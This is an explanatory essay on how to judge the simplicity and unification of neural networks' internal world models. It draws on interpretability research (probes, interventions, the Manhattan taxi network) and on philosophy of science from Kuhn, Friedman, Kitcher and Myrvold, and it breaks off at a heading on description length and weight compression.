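# Evaluating the Simplicity and Unification of AI Systems' Internal World Models

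## World models in AI systems and what there is to judge

A world model represents the state of some part of the world and the rules by which that state changes. The idea predates artificial intelligence. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism with a "small-scale model" of its surroundings in its head could use it to try out alternatives before acting. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts that AI researchers built such models by hand in the 1960s, and that some had given up on them by the late 1980s. Interest revived once neural networks began to form internal approximations of their surroundings that nobody had programmed.

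The term "world model" has no agreed definition, and people now also apply it to systems that generate video or three-dimensional scenes. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) excludes these systems because a plausible-looking video does not show that anything inside the generator tracks states and the transitions between them. A state here is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next.

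Two systems can give the same right answers even though one holds a compact model and the other a patchwork of rules. For example, one program could report the board after any sequence of moves in tic-tac-toe by keeping a grid of nine squares and putting each mark where it belongs. Another could look up the board in a table with a row for every legal sequence of moves, about 550,000 in all. Both programs would always be right, but the game has only 5,478 different positions, so the table would store each one about a hundred times on average. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, use such a table to argue that perfect accuracy does not establish a world model, since it seems unhelpful to call the table a model of the game.

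Judged by accuracy alone, the table would even come out ahead. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, points out that with enough observations of every distinct input, a lookup table approximates the lowest error any prediction rule could reach. Its weakness is inputs it has no row for, which come up constantly in almost every domain, though never in tic-tac-toe.

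Most of the interesting cases lie between the grid and the table. A heuristic is a rule that gives right answers in a limited range of cases without capturing why they are right. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes one in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025). A network that classified photographs of skin lesions treated a ruler in the picture as a sign of cancer, because rulers appeared more often beside malignant lesions in its training photographs. A single rule like that soon fails, but thousands of them that cover one another's gaps might match a compact model on nearly every familiar input.

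A network's errors can also mislead us about its world model. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan, and the most accurate one chose legal turns 99% of the time. They reconstructed a tangled street map from its outputs and concluded that the network was very far from recovering the real one. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) reports that the network does contain a faithful map of the intersections and streets. Its errors came from losing track of its position on that map. Quanta Magazine and Liang had both cited the Manhattan work as an example of skilled route-finding without a coherent map, but that interpretation no longer holds for this network.

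### Training by prediction

A neural network computes its output through a long series of simple arithmetic operations that depend on adjustable numbers called weights. In training by prediction, a program gives the network the start of a sequence (words, game moves, the positions of a planet), compares its prediction of the next item with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. The program repeats this an enormous number of times, and nobody supplies the rules of the game or the law of motion. For each input, the network's layers compute intermediate numbers called activations. Any world model the network has is in these activations and the weights that produce them.

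Fine-tuning further trains a trained network on a smaller dataset, usually for a new task. How the network learns the new task can reveal something about what it learned in its earlier training.

In grokking, a network learns to answer every training example correctly but generalises to new examples only after much more training. Its answers to the training examples are correct both before and after it generalises, so the change must be in how it produces them.

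### A definition that researchers can test

Li and colleagues explain their definition with a robot vacuum cleaner. The world, *W*, is a real living room. The camera is the observation function, α, which turns the world into data, *X*, in this case images. The network is a function *f* from images to motor commands, *Y*. Cutting the network at a middle layer splits *f* into *f*₁, which turns images into activations, *Z*, and *f*₂, which turns those activations into commands.

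Suppose there is also a floor plan, *M*, with a dot on it for the robot. Someone who can see the room can mark the dot directly, and that is a function φ from *W* to *M*. The other route is to let the camera take its picture, run the first half of the network, and read the robot's position off the activations with a function *g* from *Z* to *M*. The network contains the world model *M* if the two routes end at the same dot, for any state *w* of the room:

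φ(*w*) = *g*(*f*₁(α(*w*)))

The result then depends on which functions are allowed as *g*. If any function is allowed, a researcher can pick one at random and define φ as whatever the right-hand side gives, and the equation will hold for every network, including an untrained one. Fixing φ beforehand only partly solves this, because a very complicated *g* can compute φ on its own. Mitchell gives an example in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), about a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. If its activations were only a compressed copy of the moves so far, a powerful enough *g* could learn to work out the board from that copy even though the network had not done so.

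Li and colleagues require *g* to come from a class of simple functions chosen in advance, usually linear functions, which are sums of activations with fixed weights. The modelling function φ must be simple too. Where the world has no simple mathematical form, they accept functions that a person can describe or a human labeller can quickly compute, though they concede that this class is somewhat vague.

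A simple *g* still does not show that the network contributed anything, since the model may already be readable from the data. Li and colleagues therefore call a world model "learned" only if no comparably simple function reads *M* straight from the input *X*. For example, counts of which words appear near each other already contain a rough linear map of geography, so a linear map of the world inside a language model may owe little to the network. Motion data have a similar problem. Floris Takens proved that, under mild conditions, if a system's state takes *n* numbers to describe, 2*n* + 1 successive readings of a single quantity are enough to reproduce the shape of the system's dynamics. A network that only stored its last few readings could therefore appear to have learned the hidden state.

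They apply the same test to the output, *Y*. A world model is "emergent" if no simple function recovers it from *Y*. When the task is to rate a text's sentiment, finding sentiment among the activations is unsurprising.

The definition is lenient in two ways. A network only has to represent the present state, not predict the results of actions, and the fit can be imperfect, because networks rarely compute anything perfectly. A network can therefore meet the definition while drawing many of its answers from heuristics, and Li and colleagues think it possible that many networks do. They treat an approximate fit as evidence of a world model that explains part of the network's behaviour. They speculate that the most anyone will find in general-purpose systems is a "local" world model, which operates for only some kinds of input.

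The simplicity condition constrains the functions that lead to *M*, but not the machinery that keeps *M* up to date. A linear readout could recover a perfect board from activations that a thousand unrelated rules had filled in. A system that meets the definition therefore has a world model to judge, but that model may not be a good one.

### Four things that can each be called simple

When someone reports that a network has learned something simple, "simple" may describe the world, the network's model of the world, the whole network, or a researcher's explanation of the network. Each can be simple or complex independently of the others, and a fair amount of confusion comes from using evidence about one to support claims about another.

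A simple world does not guarantee a simple internal model, as the half-million-row table for tic-tac-toe shows. Conversely, the vacuum cleaner may need only a dot on a floor plan, even though nobody could write down the living room's full state.

A network's size is a poor guide to the size of the world model inside it. The Manhattan network has 48 layers and roughly 1.5 billion weights to represent a map of about 4,500 intersections. Some of those weights store the map, others track the taxi's position or steer it towards its goal, and some may do nothing useful.

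An explanation of a network is a researcher's account of how it works. It can be short even when the network's model is not, or when the network has no model. "It looks the answer up in a table" is a brief, true and complete account of the second tic-tac-toe program. A compact mechanism can also be hard to explain. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions a small network trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. A person might do such sums with simple carries, but the network learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, and researchers understood it only in retrospect. Whether a short explanation deserves more belief than a long one is a separate question with its own literature.

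### Internal and stated world models

An internal world model is one that a network carries in its activations and weights, whether or not the system can describe it. A stated world model is one that a system writes out in words, equations or code. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes systems with stated world models that predict the next state as text. One of them, WebDreamer, uses a language model to describe what each possible action on a web page would lead to before choosing one. Anyone can read and correct these predictions, but their accuracy drops as the chain of predicted states grows longer.

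Stated models are attractive to judge because they are easy to inspect, but what a system states need not match what drives its behaviour. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) measures one kind of mismatch by counting how often a model misuses concepts it has defined correctly, for instance when classifying or generating examples. Models are much worse at using the concepts than at defining them.

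A chat model's answers can also understate what it has learned. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) defines the "inarticulate gap" as a chat model's accuracy on grammar when researchers measure it directly minus its accuracy when they ask through the chat interface. For the languages with the most training text, the mean gap in the Gemma 3 family shrank from 0.228 to 0.038 as the models grew. The gap also looks small for the languages with the least text, but direct accuracy there is already close to chance, so the models have learned little grammar that their chat answers could fail to show.

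Both studies compare one kind of performance with another, and neither extracts a world model from the activations, so they provide only indirect evidence about internal world models. They are still enough to show that a system's ability to write down a short, correct law does not imply that the law organises its own predictions.

### Tools for looking inside

A probe is a small model, usually linear, that a researcher trains to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. In practice, it implements the function *g*. Sharkey and colleagues stress that probes detect correlations, so a probe may find information in the activations that the rest of the network never uses. A probe can also find only what someone thought to look for.

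Researchers can test whether a network uses the information it encodes by changing its activations partway through a computation and observing the output. Li and colleagues give the example of a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network generated positive text when the experimenters fixed that neuron at one and negative text when they fixed it at zero. Beckmann and colleagues intervened on the Manhattan network. They chose pairs of intersections that were one move from the same goal but required different moves, then edited the activations to shift the taxi's encoded position from one intersection to the other. The network produced the right move for the new position in 93% of 200 test cases. It never did so without the edit, and did so only 8% of the time when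 the edits used random intersections.

They were adding and subtracting features. A feature is a direction in a network's activations, meaning a weighted combination of them, that stands for some property of the input. Researchers look for directions rather than single neurons, since single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, although the neuron in the review network is an exception.

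A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out one computation. To find one, researchers pick a task, intervene on the parts to see which matter for it, then guess what each does and test the guess. They check whether the circuit alone behaves like the full network, whether any of its parts are idle, and whether anything they left out matters. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a progression from probing, which tests whether a network encodes a property, to intervention, which tests whether a component causes a behaviour, to circuit analysis, which aims to identify the algorithm that connects input to output. Identifying the algorithm is the hardest of the three, but it is necessary for determining whether a world model runs on one rule or on hundreds.

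Symbolic regression searches for a short formula, built from variables, constants and operations, that fits a set of numbers. The numbers can come from any source. For example, it may find a law of motion from measurements of a planet. When the numbers are a network's outputs, the formula describes those outputs and may or may not resemble how the network computes them.

### Simplicity, unification and organisation

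Simplicity is economy in what a model contains, and different measures of it can disagree. Unification means handling many different cases with one law or mechanism. A formula for the orbit of Mars alone could be very simple but unify almost nothing. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) draws a related contrast between Kepler's geometric fits to the planets' paths and the simple dynamical laws that Newton found behind them. Organisation is how a model's parts are arranged, especially whether the model reuses shared structure and keeps independent matters apart.

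Gupta and Pruthi argue that a world model can be complete and still miss what unifies its subject, so having one does not amount to understanding. They use Douglas Hofstadter's example of a computer made of falling dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. When the input is 641, one particular domino never falls. A model that tracks every domino can predict this perfectly, but its explanation is that no neighbouring domino fell either, and so on back down the chain. The better explanation is that 641 is prime, which accounts for the whole pattern at once. Gupta and Pruthi anticipate the reply that primality could be added to the list of states, and object that a framework able to absorb any concept this way becomes hard to falsify.

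The difficulty for measurement is clear even without settling what understanding is. A researcher who probes for dominoes will find them, and will be able to read each one with a linear function. This satisfies the definition of Li and colleagues, but the researcher still hasn't learned whether the network represents primality.

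## What simplicity and unification mean for scientific theories

Scientists tend to prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the evidence equally well. People usually call this preference Ockham's razor, but Sober (2026) points out in *Ockham's Razor* that the name covers several different principles. "Unification" also has more than one meaning. Most of the philosophers surveyed in Zukerman's (2024) *A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues* use it to mean explaining more kinds of fact with the same amount of theory, while Peter Lipton uses it to mean not introducing fundamentally new kinds of phenomena.

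### Three ways to count simplicity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* distinguishes parsimony from elegance. Parsimony concerns what has to exist for a theory to be true, and most philosophers measure it by the number of kinds of thing. Elegance concerns the number and conciseness of the theory's basic principles. The two often conflict, because adding an entity can be the easiest way to keep the principles concise. When known planets strayed from their predicted paths, astronomers posited an unseen planet, Neptune, rather than complicate the laws of celestial mechanics.

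Neptune was only one more planet, so it didn't make the theory less parsimonious if we count kinds of things. The neutrino is a clearer example of parsimony conflicting with elegance, because it was a new kind of particle. In the 1930s, physicists studying beta decay, in which a radioactive atom emits an electron, found that the particles' total spin was ½ lower afterwards than before. They could have said that total spin stays constant except in beta decay. That would have been more parsimonious, because it needed no new kind of particle, but the exception would have made the law less elegant. Instead, they kept the law and added the neutrino to carry away the missing spin.

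Ten neutrinos with a spin of 1/20 each would have accounted for the missing spin of 1/2 just as well as a single neutrino with a spin of 1/2. But no experiment had ever found a missing spin of 1/20. That is easy to explain if no particle has that spin, whereas the ten-neutrino theory needs a further law, for instance that neutrinos are always emitted in groups of ten. In this case, the theory with fewer particles also needs fewer laws.

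Statisticians measure simplicity by counting adjustable parameters, the numbers in a theory that have to be estimated from data. The family of straight lines, *y* = *a* + *bx*, has two, and the family of parabolas, *y* = *a* + *bx* + *cx*², has three. An ellipse has more parameters than a circle, so circular orbits are simpler than elliptical ones by this measure. The two are equally parsimonious, because an elliptical orbit doesn't require any additional objects.

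Parameter counts don't capture some of what people mean by "simple". When Gregor Mendel crossed varieties of pea, the ratio of dominant to recessive traits averaged 2.98 to 1, and he took the true ratio to be 3 to 1. A hypothesis that sets the ratio at 2.98 has no adjustable parameters, and neither does one that sets it at 3, yet 3 is plainly the simpler number. Description length, the number of bits it takes to write a theory down, can capture the difference, though it depends partly on the language used to write the theory.

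### Kuhn's five criteria

The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn (1977), in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, lists five characteristics of a good theory:

- Accuracy: its consequences agree with existing experiments and observations.
- Consistency: it contradicts neither itself nor the accepted theories of related matters.
- Scope: its consequences reach well beyond what its inventors designed it to explain.
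- Simplicity: it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise be isolated and, taken together, confused.
- Fruitfulness: it leads to new phenomena, or to unnoticed relationships among known ones.

Simplicity in this sense is closer to what other philosophers call unification than to any of the three counts above.

Scientists who accept all five criteria can still choose different theories without any of them making a mistake, partly because the criteria are imprecise and partly because they conflict. Even a single criterion, such as accuracy, can support one theory on some facts and its rival on others. The oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, which the phlogiston theory had scarcely attempted, but only the phlogiston theory could explain why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. A chemist choosing the more accurate theory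 had to decide which of these facts mattered more.

Kuhn also discusses the choice between Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy and Copernicus's Sun-centred one. Both had to account for retrograde motion, in which a planet that normally drifts in one direction against the stars moves backwards for a while before resuming its usual direction. In Ptolemy's system, each planet moves around a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels around a larger circle about the Earth. The planet appears to reverse when the epicycle carries it backwards faster than the larger circle carries it forwards. In Copernicus's system, no planet reverses its orbital motion, and Mars only seems to go backwards when the Earth, on a faster inner orbit, overtakes it.

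Ptolemy's system was more consistent with the physics of the day, which needed a stationary Earth to explain how stones fall and water pumps work. Neither system was more accurate until Kepler revised the Copernican one, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Which system was simpler depended on what one counted. For the rough features of planetary motion, Copernicus needed one circle per planet and Ptolemy two. But astronomers spent their time computing where a planet would be on a particular night, which took about the same amount of work in both systems.

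Kuhn thought that shared criteria still play a vital role in choosing between theories. Samir Okasha later reached a more pessimistic conclusion. He used Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about combining voters' preferences, to argue that no rule meeting certain desirable conditions can combine each criterion's ranking of the competing theories into a single overall ranking. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* responds to Okasha by drawing on Kuhn's claims about the subjective elements in scientists' judgments.

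The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Simplicity* credits Copernicus with reducing the number of epicycles and free parameters. That is true of his system in outline, but barely true of the finished version if Kuhn's count is right. In an earlier book, Kuhn counted more than thirty circles in each of the full systems, Ptolemy's and Copernicus's, and called the initial choice between them a matter of taste. Myrvold (2003), in *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification*, considers that verdict premature because a count of circles leaves out how each system gets the motions right.

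Nothing in the geometry of Ptolemy's system connects one planet's epicycle to another's or to the Sun, but Ptolemy had to connect them all to the Sun to match the sky. For Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, the line from the centre of the epicycle to the planet always stays parallel to the line from the Earth to the Sun. For Mercury and Venus, the centre of the epicycle always lies in the Sun's direction. Ptolemy knew about this pattern but had no explanation for it. In the Copernican system, the pattern appears because we observe the planets from an Earth that itself orbits the Sun.

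### Friedman: fewer brute facts

Friedman (1974) argues in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* that this kind of gain is what makes a theory explanatory. On his account, science increases understanding by reducing the number of independent brute facts, which people have to accept without explanation. His main example is the theory that a gas consists of moving molecules. It explains the Boyle-Charles law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, as well as how fast gases diffuse and how much heat they absorb. It therefore replaces three brute facts with one, that molecules obey the laws of mechanics. If it explained only the Boyle-Charles law, it would replace one brute fact with another. The same laws of mechanics also cover falling bodies and planets.

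Brute facts are hard to count. Somebody could join the Boyle-Charles law, Graham's law of diffusion, Galileo's law of falling bodies and Kepler's laws with the word "and", and call the result a single law. This would reduce four brute facts to one without improving anyone's understanding. We can't rule it out on the grounds that the long sentence is equivalent to four shorter ones, because any sentence is equivalent to some set of several sentences.

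Friedman replies that the parts of a statement count as separate laws only if they are independently acceptable. One statement is acceptable independently of another if sufficient grounds for accepting the first need not be sufficient for accepting the second. Experiments on gases can establish the Boyle-Charles law without establishing anything about planets, so the long sentence counts as at least four laws. The test also gives a sensible answer for retrograde motion. An astronomer could establish that Mars's motion keeps step with the Sun without any evidence about Jupiter, so "every planet's motion keeps step with the Sun" counts as five brute facts in Ptolemy's theory. Copernicus needs only one, that the Earth goes round the Sun along with the other planets.

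Friedman's account depends on independent acceptability, but he concedes that he has nothing very illuminating to say about what it is. Whether grounds are sufficient for accepting a claim presumably depends on what people already believe. An astronomer confident that all planets behave alike might treat evidence about Mars as enough for Jupiter too. Ptolemy's five brute facts would then count as one, without any change to his theory.

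### Kitcher: few patterns, many conclusions

Kitcher (1981), in *Explanatory Unification*, developed a different account, which he worked out in more detail in 1989. Kitcher counts the patterns of argument that people use to derive facts, not the facts themselves. A pattern is an argument with blanks in it, along with instructions for filling the blanks and a note of which lines are premises and which follow from them. A Copernican pattern for retrograde motion might run:

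1. The Earth goes round the Sun on a circle of radius 1 in 1 year.
2. Planet *P* goes round the Sun in the same direction, on a circle of radius *R*, in *T* years.
3. An observer on the Earth sees *P* along the line that joins the two.
4. Therefore *P* appears to move backwards whenever the faster of the two overtakes the slower.

The instructions are to replace *P* with the name of a planet and *R* and *T* with its measured values. Lines 1 to 3 are premises, and line 4 follows by geometry once the values are filled in.

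In Kitcher's account, a set of argument patterns unifies more when it yields more conclusions, contains fewer patterns, and has more stringent patterns, meaning ones that are harder for an argument to fit. Without the stringency condition, a "pattern" consisting of some premises followed by a conclusion would fit every argument and count as unifying all of science. Kitcher also rules out selective use, so someone who accepts a pattern as explaining the path of Mars can't reject it for Venus if it works equally well there.

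The Copernican pattern covers all five planets, and line 1 is the same for each. Ptolemy needs one pattern for the three outer planets, another for Venus and a more complicated one for Mercury, and each must include a premise that ties the planet to the Sun. Kitcher gives no general rule for weighing fewer patterns against greater stringency or more conclusions, and he accepts that some cases may have no definite answer. This case doesn't need a rule, because Copernicus does at least as well as Ptolemy on all three criteria.

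The main objection is that derivations work in both directions, but explanations usually don't. An astronomer can calculate the interval between Mars's retrograde episodes from its orbital period, or the orbital period from the interval. Yet no one thinks Mars's orbital period is explained by when the planet appears to move backwards. The textbook example is a flagpole, whose height anyone can work out from its shadow. Kitcher replies that many objects don't cast shadows from which all their dimensions can be calculated, so arguments from shadows yield fewer conclusions and belong to a less unified system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* objects that shadows would not explain heights even if every object cast a suitable one.

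Barnes (1992) considers the asymmetry fatal to Kitcher's theory, and the reply about shadows does not help with Newtonian mechanics. Using the same laws, we can derive the planets' future positions and velocities from their present ones, or their present ones from their future ones. There are as many derivations in one direction as in the other, and their premises are of the same kind, so the two sets are equally unified. One could accept that fundamental physics has no preferred direction of explanation, but Kitcher wants to derive ordinary judgments about cause and effect from unification, and those judgments do have a direction.

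Another worry raised in the encyclopedia is that unification can be purely formal. Lagrange's equations for mechanics also describe electric circuits, but this does not unify gravity with electricity. Kitcher's criteria favor deriving a lot from a few patterns, and it is doubtful that they can distinguish a shared mathematical form from a shared cause.

### Myrvold: one phenomenon informs about another

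Myrvold asks whether unification is a reason to believe a theory, which is a narrower question than whether it explains anything. He starts with a measure, in bits, of how much learning *p* tells someone about *q*, given background knowledge *b*:

I(*q*, *p* | *b*) = log₂ [ Pr(*q* | *p* & *b*) / Pr(*q* | *b*) ]

Pr(*q* | *b*) is the probability of *q* given *b*. If learning *p* doubles the probability of *q*, the result is 1 bit, and if it makes no difference, the result is 0. A hypothesis *h* unifies two phenomena to the extent that assuming *h* makes them more informative about each other than they were already:

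U(*p*₁, *p*₂; *h* | *b*) = I(*p*₁, *p*₂ | *h* & *b*) − I(*p*₁, *p*₂ | *b*)

Mars goes around the sky once every 1.88 years on average, and its retrograde episodes come 2.14 years apart. In the Copernican theory, the first number determines the second. Earth completes 1 orbit a year and Mars completes 1/1.88, or 0.532, so Earth gains 0.468 of a lap each year and overtakes Mars every 1/0.468, or 2.14, years. In a bare Ptolemaic theory, where the epicycle may turn at any speed, the second number can't be derived from the first.

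Suppose, for illustration, that before anyone measured the interval, 64 values were equally likely under either theory. If the Copernican theory is true, learning the period raises the probability of the correct interval from 1/64 to 1, a gain of 6 bits. Under the bare Ptolemaic theory, the probability stays at 1/64, so the gain is 0 bits. U subtracts the same term for both theories, so the Copernican theory unifies the two facts by 6 bits more.

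Myrvold then derives from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, how much two pieces of evidence support a hypothesis together:

I(*h*, *e*₁ & *e*₂ | *b*) = I(*h*, *e*₁ | *b*) + I(*h*, *e*₂ | *b*) + U(*e*₁, *e*₂; *h* | *b*)

The joint support for a theory is the support from each piece of evidence alone plus the degree to which the theory unifies them. If neither number about Mars favours either theory alone, the two together still favour Copernicus by a factor of 64 (2⁶). The other planets add to this, and the argument does not require assuming that nature is simple.

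This measure also avoids the conjunction trick that troubled Friedman. If the hypothesis is just "*p*₁ and *p*₂", assuming it makes both certain, so learning one gives no further information about the other. Two phenomena that were independent beforehand therefore get a unification score of zero. For the same reason, a theory with all its parameters fixed gets no credit. The measure applies to theories whose parameters are still open.

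Ptolemy's actual theory also tied the planets to the Sun, so the period of Mars fixes the interval there too. Myrvold agrees that this strengthened theory gets the same boost, but it is only one special case of the bare theory and should start with a much lower probability. With the invented figures, it starts at 1/64 of the bare theory's probability, and the boost only raises it to the bare theory's level. If the bare Ptolemaic and Copernican theories started out equally probable, the strengthened theory ends up 1/64 as probable as the Copernican one. Someone with independent reasons to think that the Earth cannot move could still prefer Ptolemy's theory, but should admit that this evidence counts against it.

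Philosophers still disagree about how far the result goes. Myrvold (2016) himself limits it in *On the Evidential Import of Unification*, arguing that a theory gains no extra support from tracing phenomena to a common origin, only from making them informative about one another. Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid, in *Unification and Surprise*, reply that he defines evidence too narrowly by leaving out observations beyond a theory's intended domain. *Unity As An Epistemic Virtue* objects that a measure of unity should not change when someone restates the same theory or evidence in a logically equivalent form. Myrvold's measure changes if someone merges the two facts about Mars into one statement, because nothing is then left to unify. But the total support for the theory stays the same, so the objection affects how he divides up the support more than whether it exists.

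### Reasons for valuing simplicity and unification

Measurements contain errors, and a flexible enough curve will fit the errors along with the underlying regularity. Statisticians call this overfitting, and an overfitted curve predicts new data badly. A parabola always fits a set of points at least as well as a straight line, because a straight line is a parabola with *c* = 0, so a better fit alone is no reason to prefer the parabola. In 1994 Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued that this is why simpler and more unified theories are worth having. They drew on the work of the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, whose criterion (AIC) scores a family of curves by

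log *L* − *k*

where *L* is the probability of the data on the best-fitting curve in the family and *k* is the number of adjustable parameters. An extra parameter must therefore raise log *L* by more than 1 to be worth including. The rival Bayesian information criterion (BIC) subtracts (*k*/2) log *n*, where *n* is the number of observations. With natural logarithms, an extra parameter then has to earn more than 2.3 when there are 100 observations, and more than 4.6 when there are 10,000. Forster and Sober see no real conflict, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, because AIC could be the best guide to accurate prediction and BIC the best guide to probable truth.

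Overfitting is less of a problem when data are more plentiful or more precise, so this reason to prefer simpler theories weakens as data improve. Myrvold argues that the support from unification does not weaken in the same way, since the match between the period and the interval of Mars is no less striking when measured with better instruments. Forster, in *Discussion*, grants that Myrvold has identified an important feature of unified theories but thinks predictive accuracy explains its value better than Bayesian support does.

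Probability gives a second reason, which doesn't depend on measurement error. The probabilities that a hypothesis assigns to all possible outcomes must add up to 1, so a hypothesis that allows more outcomes must assign less to each on average. Suppose one hypothesis allows 10 equally likely outcomes and another allows 1,000, including those 10. If one of the 10 occurs, the narrower hypothesis gave it a probability of 1/10 and the broader one 1/1,000, a likelihood ratio of 100. If each hypothesis started with a probability of 1/2, the narrower one now has a probability of about 99%. The narrower hypothesis was also easier to refute, because any of the other 990 outcomes would have ruled it out.

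The argument concerns how a hypothesis spreads its probability over outcomes, which is not quite the same as how many parameters it has. A hypothesis with 1,000 possible outcomes that put half its probability on the one that occurred would beat the narrower hypothesis by 5 to 1. But the argument does explain some preferences for fewer entities. If one unseen planet could account for the disturbances in another planet's orbit, two or more could as well, but most of the ways they could move would produce different disturbances.

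Unlike the likelihood argument, an older argument from Harold Jeffreys assumes that simpler laws are more probable before any evidence comes in. Karl Popper pointed out that the family of parabolas includes every straight line, so the true law cannot be more likely to be a line than to be in that family. One remedy is to exclude lines from the family by requiring that *c*, the coefficient of the squared term, not be zero.

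Unified theories can also draw support from more of the evidence, and Newton's inverse-square law of gravity is a good illustration. Suppose that one force pulls all the planets towards the Sun and varies with distance *r* as *r*^λ. Newton showed that for a nearly circular orbit whose farthest point from the Sun advances by *p* degrees each revolution,

λ = 1 / (*p*/360 + 1)² − 3

If the orbit's farthest point stays still, *p* is 0 and λ is −2, which is the inverse-square law. An advance of 3.6 degrees per revolution would make λ about −2.02. The same λ also determines how the planets' periods depend on their distances, and −2 gives Kepler's rule that the period grows as the 3/2 power of the distance. Measurements of one orbit's stability are therefore evidence about the periods of all the planets, and vice versa. If each planet had its own force law, this agreement would be a coincidence.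 Myrvold remarks that if the separate laws had to match, it would be hard to understand what makes them separate.

Simple theories are also easier for people to grasp and use. This advantage comes mainly from elegance, the conciseness of a theory's principles. Positing fewer kinds of thing has no such obvious convenience, and it can make the principles longer. Sober (1998), in *Simplicity (in scientific theories)*, considers the practical and aesthetic appeal of simple theories obvious, but finds it puzzling how simplicity could be a guide to truth. According to Heather Douglas, as summarized by King (2025) in *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models*, a theory's simplicity in itself is convenient, but its simplicity in relation to the evidence is what bears on whether to believe it.

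Convenience can strongly influence what scientists work on, but other practical considerations can outweigh it. King describes particle physicists who now pursue complex models of narrow scope. Since the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012, their experiments have found no elementary particle beyond those in the Standard Model, the established theory of particle physics, and a more powerful collider is decades away. They therefore look for ideas that are radically new or testable with existing machines.

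## Measuring simplicity by description length

Description length measures the simplicity of a theory, a table or a neural network on the same scale, in bits. The ideal measure is impossible to compute, so researchers use several substitutes. These capture somewhat different things, and they don't always rise and fall together.

### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x* is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* and stops:

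K(*x*) = min { length of *p* : running *p* prints *x* }

A string of a million 1s has low complexity because a short program can print "1" a million times, and writing the number one million takes only about 20 bits. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no pattern that would allow a shorter description, so the shortest program that prints it is about as long as the record. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) applies the same reasoning to neural networks. A network that has learned a simple pattern should have low complexity however many weights it has, while one that has memorised random labels must have high complexity.

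No program can compute K for every string. Suppose one could. Someone could then write a program that goes through all strings in order, computes the complexity of each, and prints the first one whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. That program would be far shorter than a billion bits, yet it would print a string that supposedly has no program that short. (If the part that computes K were itself enormous, a larger threshold would produce the same contradiction.)

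An upper bound on a string's complexity is easy to get, since a compressed file plus the software to decompress it is a program that prints the original. Lower bounds are much harder. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) cites Gregory Chaitin's theorem that nobody can prove within a given formal system that any particular string's complexity exceeds a certain limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, even though nearly all long strings exceed it. Compressing a network to a small size therefore shows that it is simple, but failing to compress it does not show that it is complex.

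K also depends on the programming language. A program written in one language will run in another if an interpreter comes with it, so for any string, changing the language changes K by at most the length of the interpreter. This constant hardly matters for a string of billions of bits, but for a short law it can matter more than everything else. This complicates comparisons between theories written by people and representations inside machines.

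### Bits for the model and bits for the data

A model can be worth having even if it is sometimes wrong. The two-part code allows for this by charging for the model and for its mistakes:

L(*x*) = L(*H*) − log₂ P(*x* | *H*)

L(*H*) is the number of bits needed to write down the model *H*. The second term is the number of bits needed to specify the data for someone who already has *H*, and it is small when the model gives the data a high probability. The minimum description length principle is to choose the model with the lowest total. Adding one bit to the model lowers the total if it shortens the description of the data by more than one bit.

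Addition modulo 113, a standard exercise in research on grokking, makes a good example. Sums go back to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and picking out one answer from 113 takes log₂ 113, or about 6.8 bits. A table of all the answers therefore takes about 87,000 bits. This Python program prints the same table:

`for i in range(12769):print((i//113+i%113)%113)`

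It has 47 characters, which at 8 bits each come to 376 bits.

A heuristic that uses plain addition and never wraps round is right for 6,441 of the questions, a little over half. The description then has to list the other 6,328 answers, which takes about 43,000 bits. It doesn't have to mark which of the heuristic's answers are wrong, because they are all sums above 112, outside the range of possible answers. The total description is about half as long as the table.

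If the table itself counts as the model, the second part of the code is zero bits long. DeMoss and colleagues observe that this does not shorten the total description, because memorising only moves the 87,000 bits from the data to the model.

The preferred model also depends on how much data there is. For only 50 of the sums, a list of answers would take about 340 bits, which is shorter than a 376-bit program, so memorising would be the preferred model under this principle.

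### Why the number of parameters misleads

The transformers that DeMoss and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113 have roughly 200,000 weights, going by the dimensions they list. At 32 bits each, the weights take up over 6 million bits, about 70 times as much as the table of answers. This total size measures how much the network could hold, so it is the same before training, after the network has memorised its examples, and after it has learned to generalise. It therefore can't be used to detect the change from memorising to generalising, which is the one that matters here.

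Weights can also be redundant. If a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, doubling the first and halving the second doesn't change the output.

In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) describe the extreme case of a network with billions of weights that starts from random values and is trained on a handful of examples. Its weights will look like noise, and no method that works on them directly will compress them much. But anyone could reproduce the network from the random seed, the training procedure and the examples, which together make a short description.

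### Compressing the weights

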